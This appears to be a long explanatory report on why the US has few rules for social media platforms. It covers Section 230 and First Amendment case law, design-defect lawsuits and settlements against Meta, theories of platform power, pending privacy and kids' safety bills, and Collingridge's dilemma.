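The FTC's general power over unfair or deceptive practices covers platforms, but the agency usually can't fine a company for a first offense. It has to obtain an order against the company, and can then seek a fine if the company violates that order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating an order from 2012.

Making general rules about unfair practices is slow, and the Federal Trade Commission has reason to be cautious. In 1978 its staff proposed banning television advertising aimed at young children. Advertisers and food companies objected, and in 1980 Congress took away the agency's power to make that kind of rule.

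The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) requires a parent's consent before a company collects personal information from a child under 13. For services with a general audience, such as Instagram, the requirement applies only if the company actually knows that a user is under 13, which gives companies a reason not to find out. The law does not protect children once they turn 13 or regulate how a feed works.

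The Take It Down Act of 2025, which covers intimate images shared without consent, is the clearest case of Congress making platforms responsible for something their users post. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up a process for removing them, and the FTC can penalize those that don't comply.

### Free speech in the Supreme Court

The First Amendment, unlike Section 230, limits Congress as well as the states. Courts apply their strictest test to laws that restrict speech because of its content. The government must prove that it has a compelling reason and that the law restricts no more speech than necessary, and it usually loses. Courts apply an easier test to laws that restrict speech only as a side effect. Much of the argument over platform laws is about which test applies.

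The most important recent ruling is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, had challenged Florida and Texas laws that limited the power of large platforms to remove or demote posts. Supporters of the laws thought the companies were silencing conservatives. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that Facebook engages in expression when it uses its own content standards to choose and rank posts for a feed, much as a newspaper editor does when selecting articles. She wrote that a state may not rearrange the feed to achieve what it considers a better balance.

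Kagan left open whether the First Amendment also protects a feed that only gives users what their past behavior suggests they want. This matters for child safety laws, many of which concern that kind of feed. The Court also sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws might cover, such as direct messages. Anyone who wants a court to strike down an entire law must now show that its unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh the legitimate ones. NetChoice won on the main principle, but the ruling made its later cases harder to win.

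In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or have it banned in the United States. The Court accepted that Congress wanted to keep data about some 170 million Americans from a foreign adversary, a reason unrelated to what people said on TikTok. Congress can therefore take drastic action against a platform for some reasons unrelated to what its users say.

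In June 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check their visitors' ages. The six justices in the majority applied the easier test because minors have no right to see such material, and checking adults' ages was only a side effect of keeping minors out. The ruling is less helpful to states that want age checks on social media, since most of what teenagers see there is lawful for them to view.

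Lower courts have reached different results on state laws about minors and social media:

| State law | Main requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arkansas, 2023 | Age checks, and parental consent for users under 18 | A judge struck it down in March 2025 |
| Ohio, 2023 | Parental consent for users under 16 | A judge struck it down in April 2025 |
| California, 2024 | No personalized feeds for minors without parental consent | An appeals court left most of it in place in September 2025 but blocked a rule on hiding "like" counts |
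| Mississippi, 2024 | Age checks, and parental consent for minors | The Supreme Court let the state enforce it during the lawsuit in August 2025 |
| Florida, 2024 | No accounts for children under 14 on certain platforms | An appeals court let the state enforce it during the lawsuit in November 2025 |

The decisions on the last three laws were preliminary, and in the Mississippi case Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. Still, states have had more success since *Moody* than one would expect from the platforms' victory in that case.

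### Constitutional limits on older industries

Earlier reformers had constitutional problems too, and the worst were in labor law. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a ten-hour daily limit for bakery workers because it interfered with their freedom to make contracts. In 1918 it struck down a federal law against shipping goods made by young children, and in 1922 it struck down a tax that Congress had then placed on companies that employed them. The Court did not clearly abandon this approach until 1937, when it upheld a minimum wage for women in Washington State. Congress passed a lasting federal child labor law the following year, 20 years after the Court struck down the first one.

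Food law met less resistance from the Supreme Court. In 1911 the Court unanimously upheld the government's seizure of preserved eggs under the 1906 Act. When it struck down the child labor law seven years later, it reasoned that Congress could keep harmful goods out of interstate trade but that goods made by children were harmless in themselves. But in 1924 the Court struck down part of a Nebraska law on the weight of bread. The state had set a maximum weight to stop bakers from passing off one size of loaf as the next size up, and the Court considered the limit unreasonable.

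So earlier legislators had plenty of legal room to regulate food but much less to regulate working conditions. The claim that rules for digital industries may be harder to establish is therefore considerably stronger in comparison with food and drug law than with labor law.

Many food and drug rules controlled what companies could say on labels. Reformers also had the advantage of passing the laws of 1906, 1938 and 1962 before the Supreme Court extended First Amendment protection to ordinary advertising in 1976. In 2002, drug sellers used that protection to persuade the Court to strike down a federal ban on advertising particular drugs that pharmacists mix to order. If Congress were writing the 1906 law today, makers of patent medicines would have better arguments against it, although the First Amendment does not protect false or misleading advertising.

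The limits on labor law ended because the Court changed its mind, and it could change its mind about platforms too. A complete reversal seems unlikely, since justices appointed by presidents of both parties supported Kagan's reasoning in *Moody*. A narrower change is more plausible, because the Court has not decided how much protection a feed driven by users' behavior deserves.

### How buyers of goods won the right to sue

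Lawsuits can partly substitute for a regulator if Congress doesn't create one. They make a company pay for harm, which gives it a reason to prevent more. They can also reveal its internal research, as the school districts' suit did with Meta's 2020 study.

For much of the nineteenth century, people injured by a product could usually sue only whoever had sold it to them. An English court set the precedent in 1842. It rejected the claim of a mail coach driver hurt when his coach broke down, because he had no contract with the man responsible for maintaining it. American courts followed the rule but soon made an exception for poisons.

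New York's highest court abandoned the rule for cars in 1916, after a wooden wheel collapsed on a Buick that the driver had bought from a dealer. In 1963 the California Supreme Court went further in the case of William Greenman, who was hit on the forehead by a piece of wood that flew out of a power tool. The court ruled that he had to prove only that the tool was defective and had injured him, not that the manufacturer had been careless. Five years later a federal appeals court let a driver sue General Motors over a steering column that he said had worsened his injuries in a head-on crash. The court reasoned that although the design had not caused the crash, the company could foresee that its cars would be in crashes.

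Manufacturers of ordinary goods therefore also had legal protection, which courts took more than a century to remove. In this respect, the internet companies' protection is less unusual than it looks. But judges could abandon the older rule because they had made it, whereas they can only interpret Section 230.

Lawsuits also came too late to explain drug regulation. Congress required safety evidence for new drugs 25 years before Greenman won his case.

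### Claims about design

The first major opening for claims against platforms came from a lawsuit over Snapchat, a messaging app with a filter that let users show how fast they were moving. In 2017 three young men died when their car hit a tree at more than 100 miles an hour, shortly after one of them had used the filter. Parents of two of them sued, saying that many users believed the app would reward them for exceeding 100 miles an hour. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 did not apply, because the company could have removed the filter without changing or deleting anything its users had posted.

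Lawyers have since built their cases on this distinction. In its complaint against Meta, New Mexico deliberately avoided suing the company as a publisher and instead challenged its conduct in designing its products, according to a presentation by the state's Department of Justice.

In 2024 another federal appeals court relied on *Moody* to narrow platforms' protection under Section 230. The case concerned a ten-year-old girl who died while imitating a "Blackout Challenge" video that TikTok's algorithm had recommended to her. The court reasoned that if a platform's recommendations are its own expression, they are not information provided by somebody else, so Section 230 does not protect them. Platforms that call their feeds speech to win First Amendment protection may therefore weaken their Section 230 defense. This would leave a company worse off, because the Congressional Research Service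 considers First Amendment protection likely to be narrower than Section 230's.

Thousands of similar suits against Meta and other companies are before one federal judge in California, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. In 2023 she ruled on each alleged defect separately. She let the plaintiffs pursue claims about weak parental controls and accounts that were hard to delete. But she ruled that Section 230 barred claims about endless feeds and the lack of default time limits, because the remedy would be to show users fewer posts.

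On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused to review Meta's Section 230 defense before trial. It held that Section 230 is a defense against liability and does not give companies a right to avoid trial, according to the opinion on FindLaw. A company that loses an early ruling on the issue must therefore usually wait until the case is over to appeal. EFF called the result "absurd" and contrary to the statute's text and goals. The wait is a serious problem for small services, which may have to settle weak claims against them because they can't afford a trial, but Meta can afford many trials.

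### The Los Angeles verdict

The young woman who won in Los Angeles, known in court as K.G.M., said she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. The jury held Meta 70 percent responsible and YouTube 30 percent. Meta's share of the $6 million is $4.2 million, about 11 minutes of its 2025 revenue. The case matters more as a test for the many similar cases than for the amount awarded.

The trial judge refused the companies' request to overturn the verdict, Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports. Their appeals may take more than a year, so other plaintiffs may win or lose many trials before they know whether the legal theory is sound.

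### The objection that design is speech

Critics of these cases think that claims about design are really claims about speech. They argue that smooth scrolling would not keep a teenager watching if the videos were dull, so a jury that blames the scrolling is indirectly blaming the videos. Novelists also end chapters on cliffhangers to keep people up reading, and no court would make them pay for the lost sleep. A platform that might owe damages for a user's depression also has a reason to remove lawful posts about depression, including ones that help people.

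This argument is strong against claims about ranking, because changing the ranking changes which posts people see. It is much weaker against a claim about a notification that wakes a 13-year-old at 2 a.m., because the company can delay the notification until morning without removing anyone's post. Autoplay and endless scrolling are harder to classify. Removing them would leave the same posts available, but users would probably see fewer if they had to tap for each one.

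Courts disagree even about simple features such as "like" counts. The appeals court upheld most of California's 2024 law but blocked its rule on these counts because the rule singled out a particular kind of content. In August 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to hide the counts from minors because he thought they had little to do with content.

### What the New Mexico judge would order

New Mexico's case against Meta had two stages. In the jury trial, the state accused the company of misleading the public about the risks of its platforms. The jury had to estimate how many people under 18 had used the platforms for lack of a proper warning about those risks. It settled on 75,000 violations and applied the maximum penalty of $5,000 to each, for a total of $375 million.

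Judge Bryan Biedscheid then decided whether Meta had created a public nuisance, an old legal category for activities that harm a whole community. Earlier New Mexico cases involved a smoky junkyard, a filthy horse corral and a noisy dance hall. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) cites internal Meta documents. One from 2019 reported that 26 percent of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers. A 2022 presentation reported signs of problematic use in 18.3 percent of teenage users over one week.

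Biedscheid found that Meta had created a nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million, including $420 million for treatment. He did not need proof of how many teenagers would have been healthy without social media, because under New Mexico law a cause "need not be the only explanation" for a harm, as long as it contributed significantly. That rule makes it possible to sue over harm that is spread thinly across a population and has many causes, which was the hardest kind to deal with in the history of drug law. But nobody can say precisely how much of the harm Meta should pay for. Biedscheid started from the state's estimate, cut the period from 15 years to five, and reduced the amount further because other companies shared the blame.

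He was much more cautious about changing the platforms. He told Meta to stop most notifications to minors at night and during school hours, to stop recommending minors' accounts to adults, and to limit minors to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined, which is still about three hours a day. He noted that many of the measures against problematic use were Meta's own proposals. He agreed with the state that autoplay, endless scrolling and algorithmic recommendations contributed to the problem, but he did not order changes to any of them. Changing them might violate Section 230 or the First Amendment. It would also put Meta at a disadvantage, because he had no authority over its competitors and teenagers would move to another app.

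Meta can't reliably protect 12-year-olds without knowing who they are, but Biedscheid concluded that COPPA, a law meant to protect children's data, prevented him from ordering the company to collect the data it would need to find out. He wrote that such problems were for legislators and regulators to solve, and pointed out that Britain, the European Union and Australia had dealt with them through their parliaments.

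New Mexico's attorney general called the judgment historic but complained that decades-old laws still limited his office, the radio station KANW (2026) reported. The new safety measures apply only to children in New Mexico, and Meta said it would appeal, according to PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*.

### The states' settlement

Other state attorneys general had sued Meta together in federal court. Their trial opened on August 18, 2026, and ended eight days later with a settlement covering 47 states. According to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), Gonzalez Rogers signed the settlement the same day, starting a six-month period for Meta to change its products.

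*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists the main terms. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. Meta must hide "like" counts from minors, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and offer a feed that is not personalized. An independent auditor will check its compliance. Meta will pay up to about $17 billion over ten years, or less than 1 percent of its 2025 revenue per year.

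Some of these terms probably go beyond what the plaintiffs could have won in court. Gonzalez Rogers had ruled in 2023 that Section 230 barred claims over the lack of default time limits, and Meta has now agreed to such limits. A company can agree to restrictions that a judge might have no power to impose, so a settlement can get around both Section 230 and the First Amendment, but only if the company has enough to fear from a trial.

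The settlement also addresses Biedscheid's concern about competitors. If other platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit for teenagers falls to one hour and the nighttime block gets longer. According to News From The States, Meta would pay only about $12.7 billion if TikTok and YouTube do not adopt comparable measures. The states therefore have a multibillion-dollar incentive to pursue those companies next.

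Cigarette companies made a similar arrangement in 1998. The four largest agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to stop advertising on billboards. They could pay less if they lost customers to companies outside the deal, but not to states that made those companies set money aside too, so the states passed laws requiring it. The settlement raised cigarette prices and changed how the companies could advertise, but it did not give anyone the authority to review new cigarettes before sale. Congress gave the FDA that authority in 2009.

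## Platforms, their users and legislators

Neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment stops Congress from creating a regulator for platforms. One explanation for why it hasn't is that platforms can enlist their users to oppose regulation. When a city proposed a rule that the ride-hailing company Uber opposed, Uber often added a tab to its app that let passengers send the city government an objection with one press. Beef canners in 1906 had no comparable way to reach consumers.

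Culpepper and Thelen (2019), in *Are We All Amazon Primed*, use the term "platform power" for the influence a platform gains from users' attachment to its service. This differs from influence gained by lobbying or threatening to move investment.

### Why users matter to politicians

Political scientists have usually explained business influence either by companies' lobbying and campaign donations or by politicians' fear that a company will invest elsewhere and take its jobs with it. Culpepper and Thelen think neither explains the deference platforms receive. Google and Facebook employed relatively few people, and nobody expected them to stop promoting their services because of a new rule. This argument was more convincing in 2019 than it is now, because the same companies have since invested heavily in data centers.

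Their own explanation is that users both like and depend on the largest platforms, whereas people love Lego but could do without it, and depended on U.S. Steel without loving it. Customers also depend on their electricity company, but they want the state to keep its prices down. Amazon's customers feel it saves them money and trips to the shops, so they are more likely to see a regulator as a threat to something they enjoy.

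A platform with users like these may not need to campaign. If politicians expect users to complain about slower deliveries, they may never propose a rule that would slow deliveries down. This makes the theory hard to test, because a bill that nobody drafted leaves no record.

Culpepper and Thelen expect this protection to fail when an issue openly sets users' interests against the company's, or when it makes people think as citizens. The same person may enjoy a cheap ride as a passenger but object as a taxpayer to drivers who don't declare their income.

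A Pew survey from early 2018 has been cited as evidence of users' trust. It found that 39 percent of American adults wanted the government to restrict false information online, even if this limited freedom of information, while 56 percent wanted technology companies to do so. But someone who dislikes government censorship may still want the government to set safety rules. Opinion also changed quickly, and by 2023, 55 percent favored government restrictions on false information.

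### Network effects

A service has network effects when each user gains from the presence of others. Ten people on a messaging app can form 45 pairs, and 20 people can form 190, so doubling the number of users roughly quadruples the number of possible conversations. The app's value grows more slowly than that because most people will never want to talk to most of the others, but it still becomes more useful to each person as more of their friends join.

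Uber has network effects because more passengers attract more drivers, which shortens the wait and attracts more passengers. The gain shrinks as the service grows, because a passenger who already waits three minutes hardly benefits from another hundred drivers.

Network effects also make it hard to leave a platform. Suppose 30 classmates use one app and would all prefer another. Whoever moves first will have nobody to talk to, so they may all stay where they are. Canned beef has no such effect, since its value to a buyer doesn't depend on how many other people eat it.

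Users may therefore depend on a platform they would rather not have. The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much money they would want for leaving TikTok for four weeks (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 2023). The students wanted an average of $59 if their fellow students stayed on it, but they would have paid an average of $28 to have everyone leave, themselves included. This is a problem for Culpepper and Thelen's account, because people who won't give up an app on their own might still vote for a rule that applied to everyone.

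### Growing too big to ban

Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in 2010. That October, regulators ordered the company, then called UberCab, to stop running what they considered an unlicensed taxi service. It dropped "Cab" from its name and kept operating. In 2013 California created a new legal category for such companies.

The law professors Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry described this strategy in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2017). A regulatory entrepreneur runs a business whose success depends on changing the law. The business starts in a legal gray area, or breaks the law, and grows quickly so that a ban would anger many voters by the time officials act. It then asks those voters to help legalize what it is already doing.

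Thelen told Good Authority, a political science site, that the United States suits this strategy unusually well. Authority is divided among many regulators, unions are weak, and investors will cover years of losses while a company grows and fights in court. But regulatory entrepreneurship explains Uber and Airbnb better than Facebook or YouTube, which had no licensing law to break.

Proposition 22 in California was the most expensive test of Uber's strategy. A 2019 state law made it harder for companies to treat workers as independent contractors, and in August 2020 a judge ordered Uber and its competitor Lyft to treat their drivers as employees. Both threatened to suspend service in the state. Together with delivery companies, they put Proposition 22 on the November ballot to keep drivers as contractors with limited benefits, and Uber promoted it in its app. It passed with about 59 percent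 of the vote, and the state's supreme court upheld it in 2024.

The result fits the theory of platform power, but the companies also spent more than $200 million, about ten times as much as their opponents. On the same ballot, about 63 percent of voters rejected a measure to regulate dialysis clinics after dialysis companies spent about $105 million against it, far more than its supporters spent. Few of those voters probably felt any attachment to a dialysis company, so money may explain much of Uber's victory too, although Uber had to pass a measure, which is usually harder than defeating one.

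### When users did not help

Uber's opponents did better in Denmark. Taxi companies argued that its low prices depended on drivers evading tax. The country's largest union hired a comic actor to play "Poul Uberman" in videos about a fan of the app whose colleagues and mother-in-law show him what it is doing to the welfare state. The videos had more than 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people. Culpepper and Thelen conclude that the union won by addressing Danes as taxpayers.

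Airbnb, which arranges short stays in private homes, has a problem in local politics because its guests usually vote elsewhere. In New York, hotels, hotel workers' unions and tenants campaigned together against the company. It tried to rally its hosts, but started too late. Airbnb has since lobbied the European Union to limit what individual cities can do, because many more of its guests live in Europe as a whole than in a single city such as Barcelona.

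In India in 2015, Facebook offered a free, limited internet service called Free Basics and spent about $45 million promoting it. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, asked in a newspaper article, "Who could possibly be against this?" The telecommunications regulator complained that Facebook was turning its consultation into a "crudely majoritarian and orchestrated opinion poll", and ruled against the service in 2016. Culpepper and Thelen think that courts and regulators, because they don't answer directly to consumers, are the greatest threat to platforms.

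Scandals over personal data have also turned users against platforms. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that American intelligence agencies were collecting data from the largest internet companies, and public anger helped strengthen a European privacy law that was already in draft. In 2018 the public learned that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users, and a few months later California passed a privacy law within a week of its drafting.

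The legislature moved that quickly partly because of the scandal, but it also faced a deadline. A property developer had collected enough signatures to put a stricter privacy measure on the ballot, and he agreed to withdraw it if the legislature passed a law by June 28, 2018.

TikTok made the most direct appeal to users in March 2024, when it showed many Americans a message urging them to call Congress about a bill to force the app's sale. The calls overwhelmed House offices, but a House committee approved the bill the same day by 50 votes to 0. Members saw a security threat from China, and the calls seem to have strengthened their belief that the app could manipulate the public. After the bill became law, however, President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcing it. He had said he had a "warm spot" for TikTok because he believed it had won him young voters. So users may have influenced enforcement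 more than they influenced the vote.

Platform power should be especially weak on children's safety. Most of the users these rules would restrict are too young to vote, but their parents can vote, and many parents want the rules. Airbnb faces much the same difficulty in Barcelona.

### Older industries with loyal customers

Food and drug companies have enlisted their customers in political fights too. Supplement makers did so in their vitamin campaign of the early 1990s. In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban saccharin, then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, because it caused tumors in rats. Dieters and people with diabetes protested, and Congress blocked the ban that November.

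The soft drink industry used California's ballot in much the same way as Uber, and it didn't need an app to do so. It collected signatures for a measure that would have made it harder for cities to raise any tax, then withdrew the measure in return for a state ban on new local soda taxes until 2031. The legislature passed that ban in June 2018, on the same day as the privacy law.

The difference between platforms and vitamin makers is therefore one of degree. A platform can reach millions of users within hours at almost no cost, and it has data on where they live and often on what they care about. Vitamin makers had to rely on leaflets and shop counters, and they had no network effects to keep their customers. They still won a weaker law than Congress might otherwise have passed.

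### Lobbying and campaign money

Internet companies spent $50 million on federal lobbying in 2017, three times as much as in 2009. Meta alone spent about $24 million in 2024. Drug and health product companies spent more than $380 million that year, although the FDA has controlled the sale of new drugs for decades. An industry can lobby heavily and still be strictly regulated, though its lobbying can influence what the rules contain.

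Technology companies have also begun to spend heavily on elections. By February 2026 Meta had committed $65 million to political groups active in state races. Leading the Future, a group funded largely by AI investors and executives, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Much of this money is meant to influence AI laws, but legislators who vote on AI also vote on privacy and children's safety.

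### Three attempts at a privacy law

Congress has considered three broad privacy bills since 2022. The main disputes have been over whether federal law should override state privacy laws (preemption) and whether individuals should be able to sue companies that break the law (a private right of action).

A House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022. Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House and a California Democrat, did not bring it to a floor vote. She objected that the bill would override her state's law without guaranteeing Californians the same protection. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, thought the bill's enforcement provisions were too weak.

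In 2024 Cantwell agreed on a new bill, the American Privacy Rights Act, with Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House committee. It gave individuals a stronger right to sue, and House Republican leaders opposed it. The drafters removed its civil rights provisions to win over more Republicans, and as a result lost the support of civil rights groups and many Democrats. The House committee canceled its June vote just before the meeting.

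House Republicans proposed the SECURE Data Act in 2026. It would replace 22 state laws with one national standard, according to IANS's *US Privacy Bill Clash Over AI and Data Protection* (2026). Democrats and privacy groups object that it would weaken stronger state laws, such as California's. At a hearing in June, Brett Guthrie, who now chairs the House committee, said, "We're not competing with Europe to regulate. We're competing with China to innovate." His economic argument is closer to the older explanation of business power than to platform power.

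Delay has made the preemption dispute harder to settle. Before 2018 no state had a comprehensive privacy law, so a modest federal law would have taken little away from anyone. Now a federal law that overrides state laws must be at least as strong as California's, or Californians will lose protection. State food laws were less of an obstacle to a federal law because many had no agency to enforce them.

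### The Kids Online Safety Act

Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in 2022. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in 2024, but it died in the House. Speaker Mike Johnson said he wanted to be sure it would not "open the door for violations of free speech", according to The Record's *Kids’ online safety bill faces dim prospects of passage this session*.

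House Republicans rewrote the bill at least three times over the next two years and dropped the duty of care. In March 2026 their committee approved it along party lines, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kids Online Safety Bills Hit Hurdles in Congress* (2026). Democrats objected to the removal of the duty of care and to a preemption clause that would have stopped states from passing stronger laws.

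Guthrie and the committee's senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, settled the preemption dispute in June, after parents whose children had died took part in the negotiations. Their version lets states go further than the federal rules. The House leadership used a fast procedure that required a two-thirds majority, and the bill passed with just under 70 percent.

The duty of care remains in dispute. The Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026) compares the bill's two versions. Both cover threats of violence, sexual exploitation, sales of drugs and alcohol, and financial harm from deception. The Senate version adds eating disorders, suicidal behavior, compulsive use, and depression and anxiety related to compulsive use. The Senate version would also require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent these harms when they design a feature.

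The House has accepted platform responsibility for harms that usually leave an identifiable victim and culprit, but rejected it for most harms that researchers struggle to trace to a feed. This pattern fits the history of drug and car safety better than it fits the idea that platforms' power blocks regulation.

The House version would require platforms to limit features that encourage compulsive use by minors, pay for an independent audit every year, and let minors turn off personalized recommendations. Blackburn exaggerated when she called it "toothless". Cantwell warned before the vote that the bill would let companies get cases like New Mexico's thrown out of court, but the text that passed says it does not override state product liability or other injury law.

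The trade group NetChoice dislikes both the House and Senate versions of the kids online safety legislation but prefers the House's. An industry source told Roll Call that companies were more used to the House version's standard of "reasonable" policies (*Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide*, 2026).

People with no stake in the companies' profits also oppose the duty of care. Civil liberties groups, like critics of the design lawsuits, worry that platforms would delete helpful posts to be safe. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, fears that officials could use the law against gay and transgender teenagers, according to his office's *Markey Statement on Commerce Committee Markup of KOSA* (2026). These objections are serious because the Federal Trade Commission would enforce the duty, and its view of what is harmful may change with each president.

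The Senate bill had 76 cosponsors when it cleared committee in August, more than enough to pass it. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, still had to decide whether to give it time on the floor. Zuckerberg had met with Thune's office in March, but a crowded calendar was also a good reason for Thune to hesitate. Blackburn said the Senate would not accept the House version, so each chamber was blocking the other's bill.

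The House has since considered stronger measures but hasn't adopted them. On September 1 a subcommittee took up a Republican bill to ban children from social media and replaced the ban with a requirement for parental consent over data, as Roll Call's *Panel punts kids’ social media ban for data consent mandate* (2026) reports. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027 will lapse.

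Users' attachment to the platforms plays little visible part in this dispute. The stated objections concern speech, lawsuits and state powers, and a politician could hold all of them without worrying that voters would miss Instagram. Some legislators who simply want to help the companies may also use these objections as cover. In either case, Senate leaders once treated the pure food bills much as legislators are treating these.

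### Companies that asked for rules

In March 2019 Zuckerberg called in the *Washington Post* for governments to set rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and moving data between services. Two years later he told Congress that platforms should keep their protection under Section 230 only if they had adequate systems for finding unlawful content. Facebook already had such systems, but smaller competitors would have had to build them.

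More recently, Meta has supported state laws that make app stores check users' ages and get parents' consent. Apple and Google run the main stores, so they would do most of the work and collect the sensitive data. They lobbied against these laws. Meta's motive may be as selfish as the dairy farmers' was, but the rule could still be a good one. Checking a child's age once in an app store may well be easier than checking it separately in every app.

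Other companies have supported the Kids Online Safety Act. Snap, which owns Snapchat, endorsed it in January 2024, and Microsoft and X followed. Snap competes with Meta for teenagers and may have wanted the same restrictions on both. It may also have wanted to improve its reputation while parents were suing it over drug sales.

### Rivals and voters

Platforms have also made enemies of older businesses. Amazon paid for a campaign to overturn a California law that required it to collect sales tax, and Walmart, Target, Home Depot and Best Buy funded the opposition. Amazon dropped the campaign in 2011 in return for a year's delay in collecting the tax. The shops complained that they had to charge a tax Amazon could avoid, and they won even though Amazon's customers would pay more.

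Rivals had less success in Congress in 2022. Companies such as Yelp and Spotify supported a bill to stop the largest platforms from favoring their own products, and a Senate committee approved it by 16 votes to 6. Amazon warned that the bill would damage its Prime delivery service, appealing to the attachment that Culpepper and Thelen describe. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, doubted that the bill had enough votes to pass and never brought it to the floor. Industry groups had also spent heavily on advertisements against it, so it is hard to tell how much Amazon's warning mattered.

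Polls suggest that most users would accept more rules. In Pew surveys from 2023, 72 percent of American adults wanted more regulation of what companies do with personal data, and 81 percent favored requiring parental consent before a minor opens a social media account. But supporting a rule in a poll requires no sacrifice, and people who say they value privacy often give it up for a small discount. The polls also don't measure how many people would change their vote over the issue.

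Publishers at least have less reason to keep quiet than they did in 1906, when many newspapers depended on patent medicine advertising. Google and Facebook took much of the newspapers' advertising business, so publishers now compete with the companies they report on.

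## Whether technology moves too fast for law

Another common explanation for the lack of platform rules is that technology changes faster than legislators can write them. The Clinton White House gave this as a reason for self-regulation in 1997. If this is right, a law could have been out of date when it passed even if reformers had overcome all the lobbying against it.

People who argue that technology moves too fast for law often add an older claim about knowledge from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy.

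### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), Collingridge argued that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about the harm and can change the technology. His dilemma is that these two conditions rarely coincide. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify changing it. By the time the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

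Collingridge used the car as an example, as Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution. Now everyone knows about the pollution, but change is much harder.

Collingridge argued that a technology becomes hard to change mainly because of what he called entrenchment. Other technologies come to depend on it, so changing it means changing them too. Competition can make this worse if every firm improves the same design and none explores alternatives. Experts who built their careers on a technology tend to defend it. Large systems such as nuclear power stations are especially hard to correct because they take years to build and tie up a lot of money.

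He thought governments that regulated early would be guessing, so he advised them instead to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and then fix it at little cost. A country that builds many small power stations can stop after the first few if demand falls, whereas a half-built giant one is useless.

A platform's feed meets only part of this standard. The company can change it for everyone within days, but finding out that it harms people may take years. The feed is entrenched mostly because video makers, advertisers and publishers have built businesses around it, not because the software is hard to change. By Collingridge's reasoning, the most useful early rule would have made mistakes easier to discover, for example by requiring companies to keep records and let outside researchers study them. Legislators could have passed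 such a rule without knowing which features were harmful.

Croy objects that being able to correct mistakes costs money, and that nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution or how much it was worth paying. Collingridge's remedy therefore needs some of the forecasting he thought impossible. Croy also argues that most cases fall between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. An electric car in 1990 was new, but its effects were far easier to predict than those of a car in 1908. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, note that Collingridge was vague about what "early" and "late" meant.

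The history of leaded gasoline supports Croy. It went on sale in 1923. The next year, several workers who made the lead additive died of poisoning, and in 1925 Alice Hamilton, an expert on industrial disease, warned a federal conference that lead was dangerous to the public too. The government could have stopped it fairly cheaply then. But the evidence about low doses was disputed, and for decades the leading authority was Robert Kehoe, whose research the industry funded. Regulators relied on his mistaken threshold for safe exposure. The United States did not finish removing lead from gasoline for cars until 1996.

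### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than law can adapt. Larry Downes, a writer on technology and business, wrote in 2009 that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, has argued that legislators write laws as if technology stood still, and that legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower.

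Thierer adds in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium* that new technologies build on one another and no longer fit the committees and agencies that Congress set up for older industries. By the time members understand one problem, a more urgent one has replaced it. Rules that do pass tend to stay unchanged. He cites a 2017 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte, which found that 68 percent of federal regulations had never been updated. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because some rules don't need updating, such as the 1906 requirement to list the alcohol in a medicine.

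The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma can occur separately, though Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, treats them as the same issue of timing. Trans fat is a case of the dilemma without the pacing problem. Food companies used much the same process for decades, and regulators acted late because the evidence of harm came late. Online fraud is the reverse, since its harm is well known but the methods keep changing.

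Faster lawmaking would help only with the pacing problem. Even if Congress could have passed a law in a week, it would have had no reason to restrict trans fat in 1920.

### An invented example

A simple calculation shows how the difficulty of passing rules late affects the case for passing them early. The numbers are invented and could be in billions of dollars.

Suppose that a new technology may or may not be dangerous. An early rule costs *E* and prevents all the harm. If legislators wait and the technology proves dangerous, it does harm *D* before they respond. With probability *q* they then pass a late rule, which costs *L*. If they fail to pass one, the technology does further harm *H*. If *p* is the chance that the technology is dangerous, acting early is better when

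*E* < *p*[*D* + *qL* + (1 − *q*)*H*]

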